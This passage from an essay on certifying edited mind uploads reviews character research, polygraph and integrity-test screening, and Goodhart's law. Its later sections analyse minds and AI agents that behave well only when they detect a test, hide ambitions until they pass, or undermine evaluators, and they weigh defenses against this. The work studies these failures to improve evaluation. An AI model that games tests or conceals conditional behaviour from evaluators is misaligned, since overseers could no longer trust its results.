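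Mixed traits would also make editing riskier. If a person helps others partly to relieve guilt, an edit that makes them calmer and less prone to guilt might also make them less helpful. Testers would need to know why the original mind behaved well before they could predict what an edit would do.

### What the situation meant to the people in it

Some critics think the experimenters misinterpreted their results. In a 1969 study, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who took no notice. John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that the participants sitting with a stranger were confused about what was happening and afraid of making fools of themselves. On this account, fear of embarrassment, itself a fairly stable disposition, explains the result better than the situation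 does.

Milgram's volunteers may similarly have thought they had a duty to the experimenter, which some philosophers say competed with their compassion. Darley and Batson suspected that some of the hurried students had not fully registered that anybody needed help. A student who didn't realize the man needed help has not shown a lack of compassion in the way that someone who realized it and walked past has.

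There is also evidence that people behave better outside the laboratory. Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and reported in 2019 that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of cases. However, most bystanders did nothing. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than four intervened, so victims benefited from having many people around.

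The objection is probably right about some of these experiments. A task designed to measure an upload's honesty might really measure its obedience, or its wish not to offend. But if the objection excused every failure, no conduct could count against anyone's character. Doris jokes about an epitaph for a man whose "ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely". A certifier cares about the reasons for a failure mainly because they help predict what the mind will do next. If a stranger's confident manner can lead a mind to do something terrible, that mind is dangerous even if it meant well.

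### Cheating and cooperation over time

More recent experiments have gone back to following the same people. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich and colleagues reported on more than 1,400 people who played several games in which they could pay to benefit others. Those who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the others, and their choices correlated strongly with the ones they made when they played again, on average about four months later. But cooperative people were not especially willing to punish others for selfishness. An upload that reliably cooperates might therefore do little about somebody else's abuse of power.

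Cheating also seems to carry over somewhat from one situation to another. Jan Potters and Jan Stoop gave participants a chance to cheat in the laboratory, then deliberately overpaid some of them by bank transfer. Those who had probably cheated were less likely to report the mistake when the researchers asked by email whether the payment was correct. This is a better test than two similar games, because the second temptation did not look like part of the experiment. The dice games in the previous section are consistent with this result, since the link between honesty-humility and lying was no weaker when weeks had passed. But in Bostyn's shock experiments, people's first decision did not predict their second one a few minutes later.

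These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that character does not exist. They fit Doris's more careful claim better, though the links between different games suggest that some traits are broader than "dime-finding" compassion. Circumstances still matter a great deal. In experiments on cheating, people's honesty depends on the size of the reward and the experiment's design as well as on who they are.

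### Consistency in edited minds

All these figures, including the correlation of 0.2, describe ordinary people, and an edited mind need not resemble them. If editors could produce minds whose acts in different situations had a correlation of 0.8, ten acts would predict a new one with a correlation of 0.88, and the more honest of two minds would act better in about 84 pairs out of 100. Such minds would be much easier to certify than any human.

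Testers could not assume that an edit had made a mind's conduct consistent. They would have to observe many different edited minds in many situations, because copies of a single mind would not be enough, as with questionnaires. A consistent mind can also be bad. Doris gives the example of a Nazi who can't be bribed to spare Jews. An edit that made a mind act on its values in every circumstance would be a disaster if those values were wrong, whereas an ordinary person with bad values might be talked out of acting on them.

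An edit might also make a mind consistent only in the kinds of situation its editors had tested. Suppose that acts in those situations have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but only 0.1 with acts elsewhere. An average of 50 tested acts would then have a reliability of 0.998, but its correlation with a single act of another kind could not exceed 0.1/√0.9, or about 0.11. If two minds were compared on such an act, the one with the better test record would act better only about 53% of the time. More tests of the same kind would make the record more reliable without improving its predictions of other kinds of act. Editors who chose their edits by the test results could easily produce such a mind by accident.

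Testers could reduce this problem by choosing situations in which many people behave badly. Doris argues that good conduct is evidence of a trait only in such situations. If an upload returns a lost wallet in front of a police officer, that is almost no evidence about its character. But if the unedited original went to 450 volts in a situation like Milgram's, the edited upload's refusal to continue would show that the edit changed something important. Testers would then need to try quite different pressures, such as haste, flattery or bystanders who do nothing, before calling the change a broad trait.

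Doris's view also suggests certifying an upload for particular circumstances. A certificate might state that the upload handles money honestly when it has enough time and somebody else checks the accounts. The certifier would then have to decide how narrowly to define a situation, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay complains that Doris never gives a satisfactory answer. Treating "handling money" as one situation may make the certificate too broad to be reliable, but treating every sum and every supervisor as a new situation would leave it covering almost no cases.

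A limited certificate could still work well for an upload in a modest job, because the upload's operator would have more control over its surroundings than any employer has over a human's. The operator could make sure that the upload never worked in a hurry and always had two supervisors who were free to disagree. The certificate would work less well for a ruler, who can dismiss the supervisors.

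## Records of screening people for positions of trust

Employers and governments have long had to decide whom to trust with secrets, money and clients, and some have recorded what happened afterwards. These records come from real jobs, where trusting the wrong person does more harm than the loss of a few euros in a dice game.

### Polygraph tests and rare spies

In 1999 the US Department of Energy began using polygraph tests to screen scientists in its nuclear weapons laboratories for spying. An examiner records an employee's heart rate and other bodily responses during questions such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" and judges from the changes whether the answers are lies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for such screening and found very little. It used 57 studies to estimate accuracy,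 all of them about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Somebody who has just staged a theft knows whether denying it is a lie, but an employee who once talked carelessly at dinner may not know whether that counts as revealing classified information. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily responses as lying.

A National Research Council committee concluded that polygraph tests detect lies about specific incidents far better than chance but far from perfectly, and that they almost certainly do worse in screening. It measured accuracy with an index equal to the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. Guessing would score 0.5, and the median in laboratory studies was 0.86.

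To show what screening involves, the committee assumed an index of 0.90, which is better than it expected in practice, and imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A "suspicious" threshold fails people on slight signs of deception, and a "friendly" one fails them only on strong signs. The last column below follows from the National Research Council's figures:

| Threshold | Result | Spies | Loyal employees | Chance that such a person is a spy |
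|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Suspicious | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 1 in 4,197 |
| Friendly | Fail | 2 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |
| Friendly | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 1 in 1,245 |

The rows add up. A simple model that treats the scores of liars and truthful people as two bell curves gives similar numbers of false alarms (about 1,660 and 40).

The test looks useless at the suspicious threshold because the base rate, the share of spies among those tested, is only 1 in 1,000. It wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 1,600 people, and the eight spies who also fail are hard to find among them. If 10,000 criminal suspects took the same test and half were guilty, about 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent people would fail, so 83% of those who failed would be guilty.

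A certificate depends on what a pass means, and here the base rate works the other way. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that somebody who passed is untrustworthy:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of untrustworthy people who pass ÷ share of trustworthy people who pass)

At the suspicious threshold the fraction is 0.20/0.84, or about 0.24, so a pass cuts the odds to roughly a quarter of what they were. At the friendly threshold it is 0.80/0.996, so a pass cuts them by only a fifth. Nearly all employees who pass are loyal, mainly because nearly all employees are loyal to begin with. Of the criminal suspects who pass at the suspicious threshold, 19% are guilty. Nobody knows the base rate for edited uploads. If half of all edits left a mind untrustworthy, a mind that passed a test as accurate as the one at the suspicious threshold would still have about a one in five chance of being untrustworthy.

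Agencies seem to prefer friendly thresholds. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report in which only 290 of 8,784 people (3%) showed significant responses or gave substantive information. Being more suspicious has drawbacks too. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved cases, and some of the officers concerned were in effect suspended for years. Officials in several agencies told the council's committee, or gave it the impression, that someone who passes is "cleared". The table shows that this is a serious mistake.

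Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, after he had begun spying. His case alone is weak evidence about the polygraph's accuracy, since a test set to flag few innocent people can be expected to pass most spies. Robert Hanssen spied inside the FBI for 15 years, and the National Research Council judged that three polygraph tests during those years would probably not have caught him before he had done considerable damage.

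The Department of Energy reduced the number of scientists it planned to polygraph from more than 20,000 to 4,500, according to a newspaper editorial quoted by NMSR (2003), a New Mexico skeptics' group. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed the need for more research on validity among the questions for Congress. The options it presented ranged from expanding the screening to abolishing it.

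### Character reviews for lawyers

American lawyers have to show good character before they can practice. Applicants disclose their criminal, academic, employment and financial history, and often their mental health, and officials check some of it with law schools and other sources. Very few applicants are rejected. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) reports an estimate of one or two rejections a year in Connecticut, or 0.14% of applicants, and rates of 0.18% to 1% in several other states.

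Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, asked whether the information in bar applications predicts misconduct. As Levin describes the study, they compared all 152 lawyers who were admitted in Connecticut from 1989 to 1992 and disciplined by 2009 with a random sample of the other lawyers admitted in those years. Their main analysis covered 1,343 lawyers. About 2.4% of all the lawyers admitted in those years had been disciplined, and the complaint came, on average, more than ten years after admission.

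The two groups did differ when they applied. Of the lawyers who were later disciplined, 5.6% had reported a criminal conviction, compared with 2.1% of the rest. For delinquent credit accounts, the figures were 23.8% and 7.2%. But when the researchers put all the information into a statistical model and counted an estimated risk above 50% as a prediction of discipline, the model identified only two of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find, though it didn't wrongly predict discipline for anyone else.

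The 50% cutoff makes the files look less predictive than they are. Discipline is so rare that hardly anyone's estimated risk could reach 50%, so the model clears almost everyone. A lower cutoff would catch more of the lawyers who are later disciplined, but it would also unfairly reject many others. Consider 10,000 lawyers, 240 of whom would later be disciplined. If Connecticut had refused everyone with a delinquent account, it would have turned away about 57 of the 240 and about 700 of the rest. That is about 12 lawyers with no later discipline for every one who would have been disciplined, and about three-quarters of the 240 would still have been admitted.

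Even these weak signs may not reflect character. Levin suggests that applicants with debts tend to come from poorer families, attend lower-ranked law schools and end up working alone or in small firms. Lawyers in such practices are more likely to face discipline, often for neglecting a case or not returning calls, perhaps because they have no office staff. A certifier who compared uploads in well-supported jobs with uploads in chaotic ones could likewise mistake a difference in working conditions for a difference in character.

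Medicine has somewhat better evidence, perhaps because the people writing the reports had watched the candidates at work. Levin cites research by Maxine Papadakis and colleagues on 235 doctors disciplined by state medical boards. Medical school supervisors were much more likely to have described unprofessional behavior by these doctors than by other graduates. In a later study, trainee doctors with low ratings for professionalism had nearly twice the usual risk of discipline. But most of those who performed poorly were never disciplined by a medical board.

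### Integrity tests in hiring

Shops and other employers often use written integrity tests. Early tests came from the polygraph industry in the 1960s and 1970s, according to slides by the psychologist Paul Sackett. "Overt" tests ask applicants what they think about theft, and some ask what they have stolen. "Personality-based" tests ask about traits such as dependability, so their purpose is less obvious.

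Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, combined 665 correlations from more than 180 studies and other sources. They published the work the next year as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, and it gave the tests a good reputation. Two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, analyzed 104 studies that met stricter standards and got much lower figures:

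| What the test was meant to predict | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct at work, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct that others recorded or reported | 0.32 | 0.15 (employee records), 0.11 (other people's reports) |
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Misconduct here includes theft, absence, drug use and breaking rules. Both teams adjusted the correlations upward to correct for unreliable measures of conduct. Ones and colleagues also corrected for the narrower spread of scores among people who already had jobs. At a correlation of 0.15, the applicant with the better score behaves better in about 55 of every 100 pairs.

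Both teams found that the tests predict admitted misconduct much better than recorded misconduct. As with moral identity scales, part of the reason may be that the same person answers the test and reports the misconduct. Ones and colleagues report a corrected correlation of 0.99 between overt tests and general misconduct that employees admitted at about the same time. No questionnaire predicts conduct that well, so both measures seem to reflect employees' candor more than their conduct.

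A certifier would learn most from studies that test applicants, wait, and then compare the scores with evidence from someone other than the applicant. For those studies, Ones and colleagues report correlations of 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. The correlation for theft alone is 0.13, although many of the tests were designed to predict theft. They also argue that faking cannot have ruined the tests, because these applicants had a strong reason to fake and their scores still predicted something. That argument is fair for ranking applicants, but it doesn't show that a high scorer answered honestly.

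Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found a higher correlation with job performance in studies by test publishers (0.27) than in studies by others (0.12). Publishers may have withheld disappointing results, but they may also have run different kinds of studies or used better tests. Critics of the 2012 analysis pointed out that the gap alone does not prove bias. Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished results. That comparison doesn't rule out bias, because publishers wrote some of the published studies and could have kept their worst results from everyone.

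The critics also complained that the 2012 team had used only part of the evidence and had counted some scales that are not integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues emphasized in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012) that even the new figures show a meaningful link with misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the excluded studies had used polygraph results as the measure of dishonesty and found correlations as high as 0.80. A high correlation between an integrity test and a polygraph shows that the two methods tend to flag the same people, who may be innocent.

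Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why meta-analyses of integrity tests disagreed. They compared only the studies that tested applicants in advance and did not rely on confessions. Neither the rules for excluding studies nor the statistical corrections seemed a likely explanation for the gap, and they could not find the real explanation without full documentation of the data. The lower estimates do fit a wider trend. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that hiring methods in general predict job outcomes considerably less well than psychologists had thought. If the company that edits uploads also owns the data on its tests, outsiders could easily be left unable to explain conflicting results, as Sackett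 and Schmitt were.

### Applicants nobody hired and thefts nobody found

Employers cannot observe how the people they rejected would have behaved. If low scorers rarely get jobs, the employees available to study have fairly similar scores, which shrinks the observed correlation between score and conduct. In the data Ones and colleagues collected, the spread of scores among employees averaged 81% of the spread among applicants. The standard correction would raise a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.24. But it relies on the untested assumption that the link between score and conduct is the same among rejected applicants.

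Lawyers are an unusually good case for study because the authorities admit nearly everyone. Even so, the few they refuse might have become the worst lawyers. Illinois refused to admit Matthew Hale, a white supremacist who later went to prison for soliciting the murder of a federal judge. As Levin says, nobody can know whether he would have taken a different path as a lawyer. The review may also discourage people with bad records from going to law school, including some who would have been good lawyers.

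The other problem is misconduct that stays hidden. None of the Connecticut files mentioned discipline for academic cheating, but in a 2006 study 45% of law students admitted to having cheated in the previous year. Clients rarely discover that a lawyer has overbilled them. Suppose that a share *p* of employees steal and that the employer catches a share *c* of the thieves, purely by luck. The correlation between test scores and recorded theft is then

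true correlation × √(*c*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *cp*))

If one employee in ten steals and the employer catches one thief in ten, the square root is 0.30, so a true correlation of 0.40 with theft would appear as 0.12. The tests might therefore predict theft much better than they appear to. Ones and colleagues considered this possibility, but assuming that theft records were very unreliable raised their correlation only from 0.13 to 0.20. Their assumption still implies better records than this example does.

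Who gets caught depends on skill and scrutiny as well as luck. Careful thieves are harder to catch, and they may also be better at giving the right answers on a test. An employer's records could then make it look as if high scorers rarely steal when in fact they rarely get caught. Closer scrutiny can have the opposite effect, making a group look worse because more of its misconduct is found. Florida admits some lawyers on conditions, mostly because of past addiction or mental illness. It later disciplined 10 of the 44 it admitted this way in 1998 and 1999, or about 23%. That is far above Connecticut's 2.4%, but some of the discipline was for breaking the conditions, for example by missing a drug test.

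### The case for screening anyway

Defenders of these programs argue that screening can be useful even if its scores are inaccurate. A person who expects a polygraph test may decide not to spy or not to apply, and a nervous applicant may confess to something the test would not have detected. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably has some of these benefits, and that they depend on people believing the test works, whether or not it does. It found almost no research on what makes polygraph screening deter people.

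Police officers who had left things out or contradicted themselves when describing their past in background checks were more likely to face discipline later, according to research that Levin cites. An agency may learn more from an applicant's lie about an old offense than from the offense itself.

Ones and colleagues answer the criticism that integrity tests reject many honest people by pointing out that an employer with 100 applicants for 10 jobs has to reject 90 of them anyway. Any test that predicts honesty at all will leave fewer dishonest people among the 10 than choosing at random would. This justifies using a weak test to choose among candidates, but not to certify that the people chosen are honest.

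Deterrence is a weak basis for trusting a powerful upload, since an official who can abolish the polygraph program has little to fear from it. An upload that has read the National Research Council's report might not fear the polygraph either.

### What would change with uploads

Some of these limits come from the harm done by mistakes, and uploads would change that. Failing a loyal nuclear physicist wastes years of training and may ruin a career, whereas developers with thousands of edited versions of an upload could reject most of the good ones, if they are willing to leave those minds switched off. If the scores of trustworthy and untrustworthy minds each follow a bell curve and the index is 0.90, a threshold that fails 99% of untrustworthy minds would also fail about 70% of trustworthy ones. A pass would divide the odds that a mind is untrustworthy by about 30, so if half of the candidates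 were untrustworthy, about 3% of those that passed would be.

That calculation relies on the far ends of the bell curves, where researchers have little data. It also assumes that bad minds do not learn to imitate good ones. The National Research Council worried that spies could train themselves to control their responses. A developer's software has far more chances to practice than a spy does.

Testers could also fill in some of the missing outcomes by giving copies of rejected minds the same closely supervised work as copies of accepted ones, to see whether the rejected ones behave worse. An operator could record everything an upload does at work, so fewer thefts would escape notice, but somebody would still have to recognize a subtle betrayal in the record. Neither measure would work for the conduct that matters most, which is what a mind does with great power. Nobody would give such power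 to a mind that had failed, and a mind that had it might control the records.

The base rate would also remain unknown for a long time. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman could estimate it for Connecticut because about 6,000 people had become lawyers there over a four-year period and had then practiced for up to two decades. The first certified upload would have no predecessors, and its copies could not substitute for them.

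## Theory of what happens to a test when minds are tuned to pass it

Nobody had built the employees, lawyers and job applicants in those records to pass a test. Developers who repeatedly edit and test an upload would be building a mind that passes, even if they only wanted an honest one. Social scientists noticed decades ago that measures become less trustworthy when people use them as targets, and AI researchers have since worked out some of the mathematics.

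### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about public policy at about the same time. His law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law can apply even when everybody is honest, while Campbell's is mainly about people with a reason to manipulate the number. According to the Fordham Institute, an education policy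 group, Campbell still thought measuring was essential, as long as somebody guards against manipulation.

Kentucky's schools are a well-documented case of score inflation. From 1992 to 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test but fell slightly on the national assessment, which schools had little reason to prepare for. Education Week (2008) quotes the testing researcher Daniel Koretz calling the gains on the state test "bogus". *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several other states, including some whose tests were quite different from Kentucky's.

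Teaching to the test is the usual explanation for such gaps, but Nonpartisan Education Review's *Teaching to the test* cites a 1980s investigation that attributed inflated scores mainly to dishonest educators and lax security. The difference matters to a certifier because better security would stop cheating but would not stop teachers from honestly drilling pupils in the kinds of question that usually come up.

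### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can stop tracking its target. One of them, regressional Goodhart, happens because scores on an imperfect measure include some error, so selecting high scores also selects errors that happened to raise them. If editors make many variants of an upload and keep the one that scores highest on an honesty test, it will probably be more honest than the average variant but less honest than its score suggests.

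In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, people prone to guilt tend to behave better at work. Editors might therefore raise an upload's guilt to a level no human has ever felt, and get a mind too anxious to make decisions.

Causal Goodhart happens when intervening on a measure, or on something connected with it, breaks the link between the measure and the trait it is meant to track. People who say they care little for luxury lie less often in dice games. An edit that removed an upload's taste for luxury would raise its honesty-humility score, but the upload might lie as often as before.

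Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. That party could be the upload itself, if it hides its ambitions until it passes, or a political faction that supplies the candidates. Suppose the faction privately gives the test to a thousand minds loyal to it and puts forward only the highest scorers. The official testers would then choose a mind loyal to the faction, even if loyalty is uncorrelated with the score among minds in general.

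These variants give three ways that tuning uploads can spoil a test. Editors can select uploads that scored well by luck, edit behavior on the test instead of the character that causes it, or produce a mind that wants to pass.

### Picking lucky scores

Suppose editors make 10,000 variants of an upload and test each one once. The scores follow a bell curve and correlate with honesty at 0.3, which is at the optimistic end of what Sun and Schwitzgebel expect from measures of goodness. On average, the highest of 10,000 such scores is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the relationship between score and honesty is linear, the top scorer's expected honesty is 0.3 × 3.85, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the average variant's.

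This is a real gain, but much smaller than the score suggests. About 1,200 of the 10,000 variants would be more honest than a mind at that level, and there is an 11% chance that the winner is less honest than the average variant. The gain is also measured against the spread among the variants, so if the edits made little difference to honesty, 1.2 standard deviations would be a small improvement by human standards.

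One can treat the score as the trait plus an error. If honesty and the score have a correlation of 0.3, honesty accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in scores, so about 9% of the winner's lead comes from honesty and the rest from error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on AI theory, describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because a tester who knows the correlation can mark the score down accordingly.

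In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) describe a situation they call benign. When trait and error both follow bell curves, harder selection can keep improving the trait, but the correlation between score and trait among the highest scorers shrinks toward zero. In the example, that correlation is only about 0.1 among the top 1% of scorers, so the test is of little use for choosing between finalists.

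All of this assumes that the straight line continues out to a score that only one mind in 10,000 reaches. The highest score in a validation study of 300 people would typically be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is too low to check that assumption.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and Thomas explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* why the shape of the error distribution matters so much. On a bell curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. An enormous total therefore most likely comes from a combination of considerable honesty and considerable luck. If the errors have a heavy tail, huge errors are much more common. An enormous total then nearly always comes from one huge error, and the mind behind it is no more honest than average.

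Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a trait V and an error X that are independent of each other. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as the cutoff t rises,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

The average honesty of the minds that pass falls back to the average of all candidates. If the tail of X is light enough and honesty has no upper limit, their average honesty instead rises without limit.

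A simple example shows how the gain can first grow and then vanish. Suppose one edit in a thousand happens to cause a glitch that adds a huge bonus to the score and has nothing to do with honesty. The bonuses vary so widely that the mind with the largest one always wins. The test is otherwise the same as before:

| Variants tested | Highest score without glitches | Expected gain in honesty without glitches | Expected gain with glitches |
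|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 0.00 |

A set of 100 variants probably contains no glitch, so the best scorer really is better. With 10,000 variants, there will be about ten glitches, and one of them will get the top score. A validation study of 300 minds would probably miss the problem, since it has a 74% chance of including no glitches.

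*Whether or Where?* (2026) makes a related point about choosing the best of many AI outputs. Researchers usually report a scoring method's average accuracy, but that average comes mostly from ordinary outputs, which selection never picks. In the paper's analysis, the tail of the scoring errors determines whether too much selection can do harm, and the correlation between scores and true quality determines how soon.

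Kwa and Thomas call a gain of zero "catastrophic". Some readers objected that it only leaves people where they started. The mind would be no less honest than before, but the certifier would have certified it because of a record score, and others would act on that certificate.

If a test's errors depend on the trait it measures, selecting for higher scores can do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which further selection is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong law in which the largest errors occur at the lowest values of the trait, so the strictest selection picks out the worst candidates.

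If a test's errors depend on the character it measures, selecting for high scores can fail even when the errors have light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the test is exact for minds more than one standard deviation from average but noisy for ordinary ones, so nearly all the very highest scorers are ordinary minds with lucky errors. As the passing score rises, the average true character of those who pass approaches a limit, and harder selection stops helping. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as zero, but it works out at one standard deviation above the mean.

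Nobody knows how the errors in a test of uploads would be distributed. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the few AI scoring models they examined. A questionnaire's maximum score also limits the size of any error, but many variants might tie at that maximum.

### Editing the performance instead of its cause

An edit that changes only how a mind performs on an honesty test doesn't make the mind more honest, however well scores used to correlate with honesty. A correlation of 0.3, or even 0.9, describes minds that got their scores in the usual way. Once editors set the score directly, the expected gain in honesty depends only on how the edit affects honesty itself.

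Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of this. The crudest is to set the measure itself, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades. Editors could do the same by giving the mind a stock of good answers. In another form, they could change an intermediate step. If honest people do well on a questionnaire because they readily admit small faults, an edit that made the mind admit small faults would raise its score even if it still concealed large ones.

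The third form is to change something that affects both score and conduct, which can be a real improvement. A more patient mind might think more carefully about the test and also treat people better. But if the editors give every variant as much patience as possible, differences in patience no longer help the test distinguish good minds from bad ones, and its validity falls.

Editors need not intend any of this. If they, or a program working for them, keep whatever change raises the score, they will keep changes that affect only performance on the test as readily as changes to character. Changes to test performance may well be easier to find, because an honest answer to a question is a small part of a mind's behavior, whereas honesty affects nearly everything it does.

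### Producing a mind that wants to pass

Selecting minds by test score favors any mind that tries to score well, whatever else it wants. A mind that badly wants power, and knows it has to pass first, will give fewer careless or unflattering answers than a mind that is indifferent to the test.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) does not analyze deliberate manipulation of scores, because the AI models of the time were not capable enough to do it. An upload would be capable of it from the start, since people learn at school to give the answers examiners want.

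*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a limit on what tests can show about a mind with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that it is being tested. One mind might be honest everywhere, while another is honest only when it sees signs of a test. If both behave identically in every test, no analysis of the results can distinguish them, and more tests of the same kind will not help. Passing therefore shows only that a mind behaves well when tested. The theorem does not establish how common conditionally honest minds are, and choosing carefully whom to enhance might make them rare.

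Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far conduct in life can differ from conduct in tests:

difference ≤ √(2 × information)

The difference here is the largest possible gap between an act's probability in a test and in real life. The information is how much the mind's surroundings reveal about which of the two it is in, measured in nats. Suppose tests and real situations are equally common. If the mind can guess correctly which it is in 55% of the time, the information is about 0.005 and the gap is at most ten percentage points. If it can guess correctly 75% of the time, the gap can be as large as 50 points.

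Testers gain a great deal by making tests hard to recognize. But a gap of ten percentage points between behavior in tests and in real situations is still large for a serious betrayal, because a mind that never seized power in a test could do so on one real occasion in ten.

A mind that wants to pass may also undermine the testing itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) conjectures that, above some level of ability, an AI agent stops exploiting gaps in its evaluation and starts to damage the evaluation system, though it offers only a partial analysis. An upload in high office could do this by ordinary political means, such as cutting the testers' budget or appointing its friends as testers.

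### Which defenses block which route

Most of the proposed defenses try to separate editing from testing:

| Defense | Lucky scores | Edited performance | A mind that wants to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the test secret from the editors | Does not block | Partly blocks | Does not block |
| A fresh final test by independent testers | Blocks, if used once | Partly blocks | Does not block |
| Several unlike instruments | Partly blocks | Partly blocks | Does not block |
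| Little feedback to the editors | Partly blocks | Partly blocks | Makes one less likely to arise |
| Stopping early | Partly blocks | Partly blocks | Makes one less likely to arise |

Secrecy works best against editing the performance, because editors who don't know the questions can't easily supply the answers. It doesn't reduce the effect of luck, since editors can pick the highest score without seeing the questions, and it doesn't stop a mind from recognizing a test. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people work out what the testers measure from who gets rewarded. Schools write new exams every year, for example, but pupils who know the usual types of question still have an advantage.

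Independent testers can expose a variant that won by luck by giving it a fresh test. If the new test is as valid as the old one and its errors are unrelated, the variant that scored 3.85 should score only about 0.35 the second time. But they can do this only once for each set of candidates, because if the editors send in another candidate whenever one fails, the final test becomes part of the selection. If an untrustworthy mind has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such candidates passes.

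The testers must also have no stake in the result. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the money. A firm paid for each certificate would have a similar incentive to find minds that pass. Manheim suggests that after candidates take a test, somebody uninvolved could decide how much each part counts, although candidates may find this unfair.

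**Combining several unlike instruments** can greatly reduce the effect of luck. If five tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with honesty and their errors are unrelated, their combined score has a correlation of about 0.58. The highest scorer among 10,000 variants would then be about 2.2 standard deviations more honest than average. This gain depends on the errors being unrelated. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat in all of them. Five questionnaires would share most of their weaknesses, whereas a questionnaire, a record of conduct and a friend's rating would share fewer. A mind that wants to pass could still do well on all of them if it knew about them. Among AI systems, combining several scoring models reduces gaming but does not eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

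Wang and Huang consider an AI agent that cares partly about its score and has limited effort to spend. They prove that, with any finite set of instruments, the agent will put less effort into whatever the instruments miss than its designers would want. For example, suppose tested and untested kinds of honesty matter equally, and results improve with the square root of effort. If the agent gives equal weight to its score and to honesty itself, it puts 80% of its effort into the tested kind, while the ideal is 50%.

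The proof assumes that effort on one quality leaves less for the others. That is reasonable for an agent writing a report but less so for character, since a mind that has lost its greed can refuse every bribe without getting tired. The other result may be more worrying for an upload in high office. The number of pairs of tools an agent can combine grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. A ruler with 20 powers has 190 pairs to abuse, and testers could hardly examine them all.

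Limits on feedback matter because scores on a secret test reveal information about its answers. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who knows none of the answers may submit answer sheets and see the total scores. The competitor fills in 400 sheets at random, flips every answer on each sheet that scored below half, and then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets. The final sheet will get about 69% right, although the competitor has learned nothing that would help with new questions. Someone editing a mind who tries hundreds of random edits and combines those that raised the score could do the same thing without realizing it.

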